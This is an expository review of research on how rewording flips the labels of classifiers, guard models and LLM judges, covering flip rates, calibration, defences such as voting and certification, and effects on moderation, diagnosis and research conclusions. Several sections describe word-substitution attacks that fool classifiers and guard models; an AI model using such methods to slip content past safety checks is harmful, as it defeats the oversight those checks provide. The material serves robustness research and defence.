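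Some of the flips may even have corrected mistakes. In one example, an agent correctly refused a clearly illegal request, and the judge repeatedly labelled this "unsafe". After the researchers moved the exceptions, the verdict changed to "safe". The exceptions had nothing to do with the case, so Weng and colleagues are right to present the change as a measurement failure. But by their own description of the agent's behaviour, the second verdict was better.

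GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier-scale judge in the study, changed its decision no more often on rewrites than on identical repeats. Its 6.3% rate of changes on identical repeats could hide some sensitivity to wording, but not much. If that noise were spread evenly over the cases, it would reduce any excess of changes on rewrites by only about an eighth. With 200 cases, though, the study could easily miss an effect of one or two percentage points.

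Weng and colleagues still rate this judge as "fragile", because 31% of its flips occurred on clear-cut cases after an equivalent rewrite. But rewriting the policy caused no more flips than asking again with the same wording, so these flips look like ordinary noise, which is still a problem for anyone who relies on a single verdict.

Here too, the result depends on how researchers handle unreadable answers. Gemini often replied in a broken format, so the 7.6% average for its three rewrites leaves out 153 of 735 comparisons. Counting all of them as flips would raise the average to 26.6%. The true effect of the wording on Gemini's verdicts probably lies between these two figures, but an automatic system would have to deal with the broken replies in any case.

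The results also depend on the policy. Under a second policy with a different structure, the average excess was between 0.5% and 6.1%. GPT-5.4 mini was the steadiest of the four smaller judges under the first policy but the least steady under the second. Testing a judge on one policy therefore gives little indication of how it will handle another.

### Swapping the answer letters

The format of the answer can matter more than the wording of the policy. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked language models whether a text was unsafe, with (A) meaning "flag" and (B) meaning "do not flag". For four small models released in 2024, Hu then either reworded the policy or swapped the two letters. The texts came from three collections, including XSTest, which has harmless requests that sound dangerous, and Ethics, which has descriptions of moral and immoral acts.

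In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of harmless texts that the model flagged, and the second is the percentage of harmful texts that it missed.

| Model and texts | Original instruction | Policy reworded | Letters swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, XSTest | 97 / 0 | 49 / 1 | 33 / 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, XSTest | 21 / 0 | 24 / 0 | 16 / 3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Ethics | 26 / 6 | 30 / 6 | 4 / 46 |
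| OLMo 2 7B, Ethics | 3 / 80 | 6 / 50 | 73 / 2 |

Hu looked mainly at whether each model made more false alarms or missed more harmful texts. Rewording the policy left this balance tilted the same way in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and collection, but swapping the answer letters reversed it in four. OLMo went from missing most immoral acts to flagging most harmless ones, presumably because it tends to choose (B) whatever the letter stands for.

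The figure of 11 out of 12 understates the effect of rewording. Llama 3.1 made more false alarms than misses under both wordings of the policy, so it counts as unchanged. Yet it flagged 97 of the 100 harmless XSTest requests under the first wording and only 49 under the second, so at least 48 labels changed. Random variation can't explain a difference this large, because the models gave almost the same answers whenever Hu repeated a test. The new wording hardly affected Qwen. Hu advises comparing models' error rates only when the instruction and the order of the letters are the same.

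### Changing a grading rubric

Many LLM judges work from a rubric, a list of criteria or a description of what each grade means. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) renumbered the grades but kept their descriptions, so that the best answer might get a 1 instead of a 5. A judge that follows the descriptions should give the same grades once the researchers convert the numbers back. But the judges' grades differed by more than their own noise could explain. As with Hu's swapped letters, the symbol for an answer influenced how often the judges chose it.

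Other work suggests that judges' verdicts sometimes depend too little on what a criterion means. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) describes a study by Bagaria and colleagues in which a classifier given only the text of a criterion, without the response to be graded, predicted the judge's verdict much better than chance. This is not necessarily a fault, since some criteria are harder to meet than others. But when Bagaria and colleagues reversed the meaning of a criterion, the judge often gave the same verdict, which is an error.

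People who revise a rubric usually change more than its wording. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts and varied the instructions in realistic ways. Telling the judge to put accuracy first changed the outcome (a win for either model or a tie) on 26.9% of the prompts, 6.7 percentage points more than repeated runs did on average. The overall score moved by only half a point because the changes largely cancelled out.

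Another version required a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions. It changed 41.6% of the outcomes, but three quarters of these changes were from a win to a tie, and only 4% of all prompts switched from one winner to the other. Because this version changed the judge's task, these figures don't measure sensitivity to phrasing.

Even with the original instructions and a temperature of zero, rerunning the judge changed 21.2% of the outcomes.

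Clearer wording can make judges agree more without making them more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) rewrote the parts of rubrics that judges had interpreted differently. The judges then agreed more often with one another, but no more often with people.

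## Why do classifiers react to wording, and what makes them steadier?

A rewording can flip a label because the text's score was already close to the threshold, because the classifier learned to rely on particular words, or because the correct label often depends on a single word. Each explanation suggests a remedy, and how well that remedy works is evidence for or against the explanation.

### Scores close to the threshold

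The same change of wording can flip the label of one text but not another. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and two texts score 0.55 and 0.95. The sigmoid function turns the sum z, also called the log-odds, into the score p, so z = ln(p / (1 − p)). This makes z 0.20 for the first text and 2.94 for the second. If replacing a word lowers both values of z by 0.5, the first score drops to 0.43 and the label flips, while the second drops to 0.92 and the label stays the same. Flipping the second label would take a shift almost six times as large.

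This can't fully explain the flips in guard models, which often changed their label even when the original reply scored below 0.25. Crossing the threshold from there takes a shift of at least 1.1 in the log-odds.

Perhaps the extreme scores are exaggerated. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the labels it gives with 90% confidence are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

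ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − average confidenceₘ|

Pinneri and Louizos found an expected calibration error of about 0.26 for LLaMA Guard 8B and 0.48 for both ShieldGemma models, but below 0.09 for both Granite Guardian models. They tried temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the log-odds of each score by a constant T. For LLaMA Guard, T was 5, which turns a score of 0.95 into 0.64.

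Temperature scaling makes a classifier's scores better calibrated but can't prevent a flip at a threshold of 0.5. It divides the log-odds by a positive constant, T, which doesn't change their sign, so every text keeps its label. Pinneri and Louizos nevertheless report that it cut ShieldGemma 9B's flip rate for ambiguous replies from 50% to 3%. The rate fell because more replies counted as ambiguous, while the number of flips stayed the same. With T at 5, the ambiguous band includes any reply that used to score between 0.004 and 0.996, so it filled up with replies that had been confidently safe and rarely flip. Pinneri and Louizos explain this in their appendix, but still recommend the method for improving consistency when retraining isn't possible.

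### Training a guard model to score paraphrases alike

Preventing flips means changing the model itself. Pinneri and Louizos did this without any human labels:

1. A language model rewords each reply several times and discards the versions it judges to differ in meaning.
2. The guard model scores every wording in the set.
3. The program calculates one target score for the whole set.
4. Training adjusts a small number of added parameters to reduce the average distance between the scores and the target.

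Training a guard model towards the mean score of a reply's different wordings, the obvious target, can teach it the wrong label. If five wordings score 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.95 and 0.98, the model labels three of them unsafe, but the mean is 0.52, so training would teach it to label all five safe. This would explain the drift towards "safe" described earlier. Some models no longer scored any test reply below 0.25, and accuracy on BeaverTails, a collection of human-labelled replies, fell by about 1%.

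Pinneri and Louizos therefore designed a "skew-aware" target. The program converts the scores to log-odds and checks whether they have a long tail on one side. If a few wordings score much higher than the rest, as in the example, the target is the 25th percentile, which is 0.20 here. If a few score much lower, the target is the 75th percentile. If the scores are spread evenly, it is the 40th, which leans slightly towards "unsafe".

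The table gives percentages before and after training with this target. The flip rates are set flip rates.

| Guard model | Flips, original labelled unsafe | Flips, original labelled safe | Accuracy on BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 59.1 → 50.0 | 0.5 → 1.6 | 72.5 → 74.5 |
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 79.5 → 36.8 | 1.3 → 2.9 | 68.7 → 72.0 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 79.7 → 65.4 | 1.5 → 2.3 | 80.8 → 82.9 |
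| Granite Guardian 2B | 67.4 → 46.8 | 4.3 → 3.6 | 79.9 → 79.8 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4 → 35.7 | 1.1 → 1.8 | 47.7 → 49.1 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6 → 33.8 | 0.8 → 3.6 | 48.0 → 49.1 |

After training, "unsafe" labels became steadier in all six models, and accuracy rose in five. But "safe" labels became less steady in five, which matters because most replies are safe. If 2% of a service's replies score as unsafe, training raises LLaMA Guard 8B's overall set flip rate from 1.7% to 2.6%. Training lowers the rate only if more than about 10% of replies score as unsafe. For the other four models whose "safe" labels became less steady, that threshold is between 3% and 8%. These estimates assume that training doesn't change the share of replies that score as unsafe, but it may well do so.

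The gains carried over to most of the unfamiliar styles, such as legal language and pirate talk. Of 18 flip rates (three score bands for each of six models), 14 fell and four rose. Three of the increases were among confidently safe replies. The largest was for Granite Guardian 8B, from 18.9% to 26.9%.

Because the targets come from the model's own scores, training can also spread a mistake from some wordings to the others. After training, LLaMA Guard 8B scored "Don't let anyone in" at 0.12, and its score for the faulty paraphrase "Prevent any unauthorized access" fell from 0.90 to 0.44. Both now count as unsafe, which is more consistent by the study's measure, but the second is probably harmless.

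Pinneri and Louizos see a two-way link between calibration and consistency because their training also lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of the LLaMA Guard models by about 30% and of the ShieldGemma models by about 10%. However, either property can evidently improve without the other. "Unsafe" labels became steadier in both Granite Guardian models, but the ECE rose from 0.05 to 0.09 in the small model and from 0.09 to 0.13 in the large one. In the other two families, temperature scaling improved calibration but prevented no flips.

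### Cues picked up from the training data

A fine-tuned classifier learns whatever distinguishes the examples with one label from the rest, including features that have nothing to do with the task. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found many such features in SNLI and MultiNLI, two large datasets for textual entailment. For each premise, crowd workers had written one sentence that follows from it, one that might be true and one that is false. To write a false sentence quickly, they often added a negation. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks".

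Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the workers' sentences, without the premises. It labelled 67% of the SNLI examples correctly and 52% to 54% of those in MultiNLI, though it should have done no better than guessing. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%.

A classifier that has learned to treat "nobody" as a sign of contradiction may well change its label when "The street is empty" becomes "Nobody is in the street". Gururangan and colleagues didn't reword any texts, so they don't show how many label changes come from such cues. They did show that stronger classifiers benefit from them. Of three models that read both sentences, the best was right on 93% of the SNLI examples that the classifier without access to the premise had labelled correctly and 73% of those it had labelled wrongly, though some of the latter may also be harder for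 other reasons.

Word-substitution searches appear to exploit gaps in a classifier's training data. In a collection of news stories, Hauser and colleagues found that the median word TextFooler removed occurred 736 times in BERT's fine-tuning data, while the median replacement occurred only 18 times. BERT therefore had few examples from which to learn how the new word relates to the topic. The replacements also tended to be associated with the wrong label. About 67% of the removed words were most frequent in stories with the correct label, compared with 25% of the replacements. BERT-Attack's replacements were much more common, with a median of 344 occurrences, but only 23% were most frequent under the correct label, so familiar words can mislead the classifier too.

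*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes a test for reliance on such cues. People who know a dataset well make small edits to its test examples that usually change the correct label but leave most of the text as it was. In one example, the claim is that pupils should wear school uniforms, and the argument against it is that uniforms emphasise the social divisions they are supposed to remove. If the claim is changed to say that schools should ban uniforms, the same argument supports it. A classifier that judges only by the argument's negative tone will get the first version right and the second wrong.

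Gardner and colleagues call the edited versions of an example a contrast set, and count a classifier as consistent on it only if it labels every version correctly. On the contrast sets they made for ten datasets, models scored up to 25% lower than on the original tests. The editors didn't look at any model's answers, so their edits, unlike the texts from a word-substitution search, weren't selected for fooling a particular classifier. A low score is good evidence that a classifier relies on the wrong features, but a high score is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a few edits can't cover every cue.

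### Training on altered texts

If unfamiliar words cause many of the flips, showing the classifier more varied wording should prevent them. Hauser and colleagues tried this with BERT. During training, their program replaced the words that most affected the label, up to 40% of each text, with randomly chosen near-synonyms. It then added the altered text to the training data with the original label.

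They compared this with adversarial training, which runs an actual attack on the classifier throughout training and is much slower. The table gives the results in percent, with training times in hours.

| Training | News: accuracy | News: TextFooler success | News: hours | Yelp: accuracy | Yelp: TextFooler success | Yelp: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94.6 | 85.0 | 0.3 | 97.3 | 90.5 | 0.5 |
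| Random near-synonyms | 94.8 | 52.4 | 5.6 | 97.1 | 29.8 | 9.1 |
| Adversarial training | 92.8 | 34.5 | 160 | 95.9 | 59.5 | 108 |

Replacing words with random near-synonyms prevented about two thirds of the successful attacks on Yelp reviews and more than a third of those on news stories, with almost no loss of accuracy. This supports the idea that unfamiliar wording causes much of the problem. Adversarial training did better on news but worse on Yelp, where Hauser and colleagues stopped it early because it needed so much computation.

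Xu and colleagues retrained classifiers to resist single-word changes. They replaced one word in a training text with a random word, a word predicted to flip the label, or a word more common under other labels. On average over four datasets, this raised ρ, the share of text-word pairs in which the word can't flip the label, by 14.6 percentage points for BERT and 13.9 for a smaller version, DistilBERT.

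Those gains are for training texts. On test texts, ρ rose by only 8.7 and 8.4 points, so part of the improvement didn't extend to new texts. For BERT on film reviews, ρ reached 99.8% on training texts but only 83.1% on test texts, and the single-word attack still succeeded on 62% of reviews, down from 94%. On news stories, the attack's success rate fell further, from 83% to 34%. Accuracy hardly changed in either case.

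At a ρ of 99.8%, only about 60 of the 30,000 words in BERT's vocabulary can flip the label of an average training review. But many more than 60 English words would make a short favourable review unfavourable if they replaced "great". The program kept the original label whichever word it inserted, so some of its examples probably trained BERT to ignore a real change of opinion.

### Tasks that turn on a single word

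In *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021) measure how easily a small change to a text alters the correct label. This depends heavily on the task. They first define sensitivity for functions of a string of binary digits, as the number of digits that would each change the result if altered alone. A function that computes whether the number of ones is odd or even has the highest possible sensitivity, because altering any digit changes the answer.

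For text, they divide a sentence into separate parts and let a language model suggest plausible replacements for one part at a time. With labels running from −1 to +1, the variance of the label across the replacements is 0 if none of them changes it and 1 if half of them reverse it. The sensitivity of the sentence x is the largest total that any division into parts P₁, …, Pₖ can give:

sensitivity(x) = max Σ Var(label when only Pᵢ changes)

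The review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" has a sensitivity of 0.93, because if one adjective is missing, the other two make another compliment likely. "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior" scores 1.88, because a change in any of three places can make it negative, such as replacing "funny" with "bleak" or "behavior" with "movies".

Across 15 tasks, sensitivity was low for sentiment classification and much higher for tasks that require reasoning, such as textual entailment. In one entailment example, changing the text in any of five places could reverse the label. RoBERTa labelled the altered texts, so its mistakes might have explained the difference. But when people labelled a sample of the texts, entailment was still clearly more sensitive than sentiment.

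This kind of sensitivity is a property of the task, not a fault in the classifier. Hahn and colleagues contrast it with brittleness, where the classifier's label changes although the correct label doesn't. The two may still be related, since a classifier that has to react to single words in many places has more chances to react to the wrong ones. That would fit the FLUKE results, in which harmless rewording caused fewer errors in the sentiment task than in the dialogue and pronoun tasks, though these tasks also differ in other ways.

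Measuring sensitivity exactly is slow, because a 20-word sentence has more than a million possible combinations of words to replace. Hahn and colleagues tried only a few hundred per sentence. Pandey, Vashistha and colleagues (2025), in *SMAB*, estimate a classifier's sensitivity to each word with less computation. They found that the estimates can stand in for accuracy when the texts are unlabelled. Using the estimates to guide a program that writes attack texts also raised its success rate by 15.6%.

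### When a steadier classifier misses real changes

*Balanced Adversarial Training* tested whether training a classifier to ignore synonyms also makes it ignore changes that matter. The researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa on entailment problems with SAFER, a method that randomly swaps words for near-synonyms throughout training, and then ran two attacks on them. The synonym attack succeeds if swapping in synonyms makes the classifier change its label when it shouldn't, and the antonym attack succeeds if the classifier keeps its label after one word is replaced with its opposite.

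| Model and training | Accuracy (%) | Synonym attack success (%) | Antonym attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, normal | 84.0 | 36.6 | 57.5 |
| BERT, SAFER | 83.8 | 10.6 | 63.3 |
| BERT, balanced | 84.7 | 25.7 | 34.3 |
| RoBERTa, normal | 87.7 | 30.9 | 55.9 |
| RoBERTa, SAFER | 86.2 | 10.0 | 67.2 |
| RoBERTa, balanced | 87.4 | 27.5 | 33.0 |

SAFER cut the success of the synonym attack by about 70%, but the antonym attack succeeded more often than before. Someone who tested only with synonyms would have seen a large improvement and missed the new errors. The normal models were already poor at detecting antonyms. In a related task, BERT classified two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems as having the same meaning, and its confidence score rose when "sameness" replaced "difference" in one of them.

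The balanced method trains the model to represent a text and its synonym version by similar numbers, and to keep the antonym version's numbers from being too close to the original's. Both attacks succeeded less often against this model than against the normal one, though the synonym attack worked far more often than it did against SAFER. The rates are approximate because programs chose the replacement words. An antonym doesn't always change the correct label, and a "synonym" can make the text ungrammatical, as in "Employers have incessant to operate motor vehicles".

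Newer language models have similar trouble. According to *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025), they fail more on short edits that change the meaning than on wordy rewrites.

### Voting over several wordings

Another approach is to leave the classifier unchanged and combine its answers to several versions of a text. Hauser and colleagues added such a step to their retrained BERT. For each text, the program makes eight versions, each with 40% of the words replaced by random near-synonyms. It then adds up the scores that BERT gives each label and picks the label with the highest total.

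This reduced TextFooler's success rate to about 4% on both news and Yelp reviews, and kept the success rates of restricted versions of PWWS and BERT-Attack below 5%. Accuracy fell by less than a percentage point compared with normal training. The retraining was necessary because voting with the ordinary BERT lowered its accuracy on news from 94.6% to 87.9%.

These success rates are probably too favourable. Hauser and colleagues searched for altered texts that BERT mislabelled without the vote, then checked how many still got the wrong label with it. A real attacker would query the whole system and look for texts that get the wrong label even after the vote. Hauser and colleagues expect that to be difficult, since random replacements make the scores a less reliable guide for the search, but they didn't test it.

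The same approach would work with paraphrases of whole sentences, and it needs no access to the classifier's internals. Suppose a classifier labels 70% of the possible wordings of a text correctly. Two people who submit different wordings will get different labels 42% of the time. If the system takes a majority vote over five random wordings for each person, the vote is right 84% of the time, and the two people get different labels only 27% of the time.

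If the classifier gets 30% of a text's wordings right, the same vote is right 16% of the time, because voting makes the more common answer win more often, whether or not it is correct. In Faghih and colleagues' test on TruthfulQA, taking the majority over all wordings left Qwen-3 1.7B's accuracy unchanged.

The paraphrases can also bias the vote. If the program that writes them makes harmful texts milder, most versions of a threat may look safe, and the majority will then overrule a correct "unsafe" label on the original. The mean target caused the same problem in training guard models. Voting over eight versions also takes eight times as many classifications, plus the computation needed to write the versions. Hauser and colleagues found that four versions worked nearly as well, reversing 92.1% of TextFooler's successful attacks on news stories, compared with 92.5% for eight.

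### What a robustness certificate guarantees

None of these tests can rule out that a cleverer search would succeed. Certified robustness is meant to rule this out for one text at a time. If a text has a certified radius of two words, no replacement of up to two words can change its label.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calculates such certificates for language models that users can only query from outside. The program first shortens the text to its most important words. It then makes 1,000 copies, keeping a random selection of the words in each and replacing the rest with synonyms. It discards copies whose meaning seems to have changed, has the language model label the others, and takes a majority vote.

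The guarantee comes from counting how many copies an attacker could affect. Suppose that a text has 20 words and each copy keeps four of them. If an attacker changes d words, the share of copies that keep at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(20 − d, 4) / C(20, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of n. For two changed words, Δ is 37%. If 95% of the copies were labelled "positive" before the attack, at least 58% still are, and "positive" wins. For three changed words, Δ is 51%, so the share could drop to 44% and the certificate stops at two.

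Wang and colleagues get larger radii by multiplying Δ by an estimate of how often an affected copy changes its label. The estimate assumes that whether an attacker's change affects a copy is roughly independent of the label the model gives it. The argument also assumes that a copy depends only on the words it keeps, but the program looks up synonyms for each word it replaces, so changing a replaced word can also change the copy. The results are closer to careful estimates than to proofs. Even if all the assumptions hold, the certificate has a confidence level of 95%, because it is based on a sample of 1,000 copies.

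With GPT-3.5 as the classifier, the average certified radius was 3.5 words for news stories and 1.6 for short film reviews. TextFooler typically changed about three words in reviews of that length, so the average certificate wouldn't rule out such an attack. In a separate test with Vicuna, a small open model, an attack program called TextBugger still succeeded on 30% of news stories and 41% of reviews. Vicuna's accuracy on unaltered texts was 84% for news stories and 91% for reviews. Wang and colleagues don't report its accuracy without the vote, so it is unknown how much accuracy the vote sacrifices.

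Certification also takes a lot of computing. Wang and colleagues produce the copies about seven times as fast as an earlier method, but a platform that certified a million comments a day would still need up to a billion classifications daily.

The certificate also covers every replacement, not only synonyms. On short texts, a large certified radius can therefore be a sign, like a very high ρ, that the classifier misses real changes of meaning. The guarantee does not cover inserted words, deleted words or reworded sentences, although people use all of these when they rephrase something.

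## What goes wrong when decisions and findings rest on such labels?

Suppose a platform's classifier flags 2,000 of 100,000 comments a day. If the flip rate is 1%, rewording the comments without changing their meaning would change about 1,000 labels. If 500 comments lost their flag and 500 gained one, the total would still be 2,000, so a manager watching the daily count would not notice the change. But a quarter of the flagged comments would be different, so some warnings would go to different people.

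### When the label is a diagnosis

A decision that changes with the wording can do more harm in medicine. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 small open models, some general-purpose and others with extra medical training, on 200 clinical questions with five possible answers each.

GPT-4o mini was instructed to reword each question ten times without changing any clinical fact, for example by replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. Three entailment classifiers then compared each rewording with the original. A rewording passed if at least two of them classified each version as implying the other, and 1,776 of the 2,000 passed. Two language models and a clinician reviewed these, with the clinician making the final decision, and 1,761 remained. This check is stricter than those in most studies, but nobody tested whether a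 second clinician would have agreed with the first.

The models changed their answer on 7% to 17% of the rewordings, depending on the model and the source of the questions. On 15% to 37% of the questions, at least one rewording changed whether the answer was right. Recasting the question and switching from clinical to everyday language were among the edits that changed the most answers, while spelling out abbreviations usually changed few. A patient and a doctor who describe the same illness may therefore get different answers.

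The flips were concentrated in certain questions. On average, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer on 7% of a DiagnosisQA question's rewordings, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points across questions. If every question had been equally likely to cause a flip, the standard deviation would have been about 9 points.

Extra medical training didn't reliably reduce flips. In 14 comparisons between a general model and a medical one of the same size and family, only one difference in flip rate was statistically significant, and in that case the medical model flipped more often. With that many comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance.

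Alkaeed and colleagues ran compressed versions of the models to save memory. They describe the effect of compression as small, which was true for most models, but the full version of Llama 3.1 8B flipped on only 3% of the DiagnosisQA rewordings, less than half as often as the compressed one. A hospital that compresses a model should therefore test the compressed version. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, and all had to choose an answer without writing out their reasoning. Larger models that reason first may do better.

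### When flips cancel out and when they don't

In the example of the 100,000 comments, the total stayed the same because equal numbers of comments gained and lost a flag. In general,

change in total = (unflagged comments × share that gain a flag) − (flagged comments × share that lose it)

In the example, the two parts are equal only if 25% of the flagged comments flip but just 0.5% of the unflagged ones do. If 1% of each group flipped instead, 980 comments would gain a flag and only 20 would lose one. The total would rise by 48%, from 2,000 to 2,960, although the overall flip rate would still be 1%. When a label is rare, even a low flip rate among the texts without it can distort the count.

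These flips can distort trends. If the platform caused them by rewriting its classifier's instruction in July, a chart of flagged comments would show abuse rising by almost half, even if the comments hadn't changed. New slang could have a similar effect.

Comparisons between groups go wrong if the classifier reacts differently to each group's usual phrasing, as some classifiers do with dialects. Suppose each of two groups writes 10,000 comments, including 300 abusive ones. The classifier catches all the abuse, but it also flags 1% of the first group's harmless comments and 3% of the second group's. It then flags 397 comments from the first group and 591 from the second, so the second group looks 49% more abusive, even though the classifier labels about 98% of all comments correctly. Collecting more comments would only make the false difference look more certain.

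If the classifier makes the same mistakes in both groups, a real difference looks smaller than it is. Let m be the share of abusive comments that it misses and e the share of harmless comments that it flags. Then

measured difference = (1 − m − e) × true difference

If m is 20% and e is 5%, a true difference of 10 percentage points shrinks to 7.5, which a researcher with a small sample may fail to detect.

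### How often do researchers reach the wrong conclusion?

Researchers increasingly use language models to label texts and then run statistical tests on the labels. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often the resulting conclusions differ from those that human labels support. By "hacking" they mean reaching a wrong conclusion through the choice of model, prompt or settings, by accident or on purpose.

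They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets, including detecting hate speech, misinformation and political positions. They ran 18 models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-4o families, with five to seven prompts per task. They generated 72 of the 199 prompts as paraphrases and took most of the others from earlier studies or the original labelling guidelines. This produced 13 million labels.

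The researchers tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about a difference between two groups of texts. One was that the manifestos of Britain's Conservative Party take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour's. They tested each hypothesis once with the human labels and again with the labels from each combination of model and prompt, and treated the human result as correct.

The table gives selected results in percent. False effects are differences that were significant only with the model's labels. Missed and reversed effects are shares of the differences that were significant with human labels. The overall risk is half the sum of these three columns, so hypotheses with and without a real difference count equally.

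| Labels from | False effects | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Overall risk | Average error in size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 31.7 | 4.3 | 31.2 | 40.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7 | 32.4 | 5.0 | 31.6 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3 | 37.0 | 6.9 | 36.6 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8 | 59.1 | 15.7 | 50.3 | 77.1 |
| Random choice | 8.0 | 93.0 | 4.3 | 52.6 | – |

Even GPT-4o, the best of the 18 models, led to the wrong conclusion almost a third of the time, and the smallest Llama model did little better than random labels. The false effects are more worrying. Random labels rarely produce them, so the models' mistakes must often have been related to the groups being compared, as in the example of the two groups of commenters.

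High accuracy on individual texts did not guarantee correct conclusions. In a task on essays, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 score of about 0.93 but led to the wrong conclusion for half the hypotheses. The risk of a wrong conclusion was no lower on tasks where human annotators agreed more with one another.

Some of these wrong conclusions are less serious than they sound, because a few changed labels can move a p-value from 0.049, which counts as significant, to 0.051, which doesn't. False effects were most common, at close to 70%, where the result from human labels fell just short of significance, but errors remained frequent far from the threshold too. The study includes no model from 2026. Newer models may do better, though among the larger models, increasing size helped only a little.

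### Searching for the desired result

A dishonest researcher can try different combinations of model and prompt until one gives the desired result. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, Baumann and colleagues found at least one combination that produced a false effect. For 98% of those with a real difference, at least one combination failed to show it, and for 68%, at least one reversed it.

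They write in their abstract that "a handful of prompt paraphrases" is enough to do this, but the search also covered all 18 models, giving at least 90 combinations of model and prompt per task. When limited to the seven best models, the search could produce a false effect for 70% of the hypotheses and hide a real one for 68%. These figures don't show how often someone could do the same by rewording the prompt for a single model.

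Baumann and colleagues also report that prompt design accounts for less than 1% of the variation their statistical model could explain, but this doesn't show that wording is harmless. They compared prompts with and without examples, and detailed prompts with brief ones, but not paraphrases. If a better prompt made the labels more accurate, they attributed the gain to accuracy rather than to the prompt. Their statistical model also explained only 15% of the total variation.

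### Rewording the instruction in two studies

*Global Automation Atlas* shows how much a published dataset can depend on how its labelling instruction is written. The *Atlas* labels 18,797 work tasks in 124 countries by how exposed they are to automation, on a scale from 0 to 3, and counts levels 2 and 3 as "exposed". GPT-5.4 wrote three new versions of the instruction, keeping the definitions and rules but changing the wording and the order of the sections. On a sample of 1,000 tasks, 84% to 89% of the exposed-or-not labels stayed the same. Switching to a different model changed more labels, and 75.1% matched.

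Between 96% and 98% of the tasks stayed within one level of their original score, but a move from 1 to 2 changes a task's label from "not exposed" to "exposed". The sample had equal numbers of tasks from each level and didn't specify a country, so the flip rate in the full dataset may differ.

The agreement rates don't show whether the flips cancelled out. If they mostly went one way, a new instruction would change the headline shares, which run from 3.3% of tasks in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. A shift of similar size in every country would leave the ranking roughly intact. Despite the flips, the labels contain useful information about broad patterns, though that is no reason to trust the label of a single task. In 19 of 23 European countries, adding the country-specific scores for AI to a simpler model improved predictions of how many firms use AI.

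In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) asked a language model which of two business models was more likely to succeed, and measured how different kinds of rewording changed the probability of each answer. Restructuring the clauses gave results 8 to 28 percentage points away from those of the other phrasings. Replacing words with synonyms moved the result by only 3 points, which could be chance.

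These figures all come from one pair of business descriptions, with 20 repeats per phrasing. The repeats show that restructuring has a real effect for this pair, but not how large the effect would be for others. Still, Weng and colleagues found the same pattern in all five safety judges they tested, where restructuring sentences changed more decisions than replacing words. Checking a prompt only by swapping in synonyms may therefore underestimate how sensitive it is to wording.

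Camuffo and colleagues say in their abstract that minor design choices can shift results by 12 to 85 points. The 85-point shift comes from asking the model to answer as an environmental activist instead of the company's founder, which is a different question, not a rewording.

### Reporting flip rates and fixing the wordings in advance

A flip rate is worth reporting next to accuracy because neither figure predicts the other, and choosing a model by only one of them can be a mistake. In the study by Alkaeed and colleagues, the most accurate model on the MedQA exam questions, a medical version of Qwen3 8B, answered 72% correctly. It was also the least steady: rewording could change whether it was right on 37% of the questions. The steadiest model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, had a flip rate of 15%, but it answered only 29% of the original questions correctly, where guessing would give 20%.

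Testing several wordings is a safeguard only if the researcher chooses them before seeing the results. Otherwise, the researcher can pick whichever wording gives a convenient answer. If each of five prompts had an independent 5% chance of producing a false effect, there would be a 23% chance that at least one did. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report all the results. They found that wrong conclusions were harder to produce on purpose when fewer combinations were allowed or when a result had to hold across several. Registration doesn't prevent accidental errors, though. A researcher who commits to a single prompt for GPT-4o still faces the 31% risk of such an error.

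Camuffo and colleagues propose a more detailed routine for tasks with a single label. Researchers write three to five wordings of the question, draw 20 answers to each wording from each of two different models, and decide beforehand how to combine them. They then report the flip rate and the agreement between models. This takes up to 200 answers per text, so it is practical only on a sample of a large collection. The numbers are rules of thumb, but there is some evidence for combining answers. Camuffo and colleagues cite work by Doshi and colleagues in which individual models' judgements of business plans were often inconsistent, but combining several models, prompts and assigned roles brought the judgements closer to those of human experts.

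### Sending unstable texts to people

The PaRTE tests showed that wrong labels flip more often than right ones, so texts with unstable labels are good candidates for human review. Correctly relabelling the 90 PaRTE examples on which RoBERTa's prediction flipped would have removed 38 errors and raised accuracy from 83.8% to 87.2%. Reviewing 90 random examples would have removed about 15 errors.

The other 144 errors stayed the same after paraphrasing, so this kind of check would miss most errors. It also requires at least one extra classification per text and a reliable source of paraphrases.

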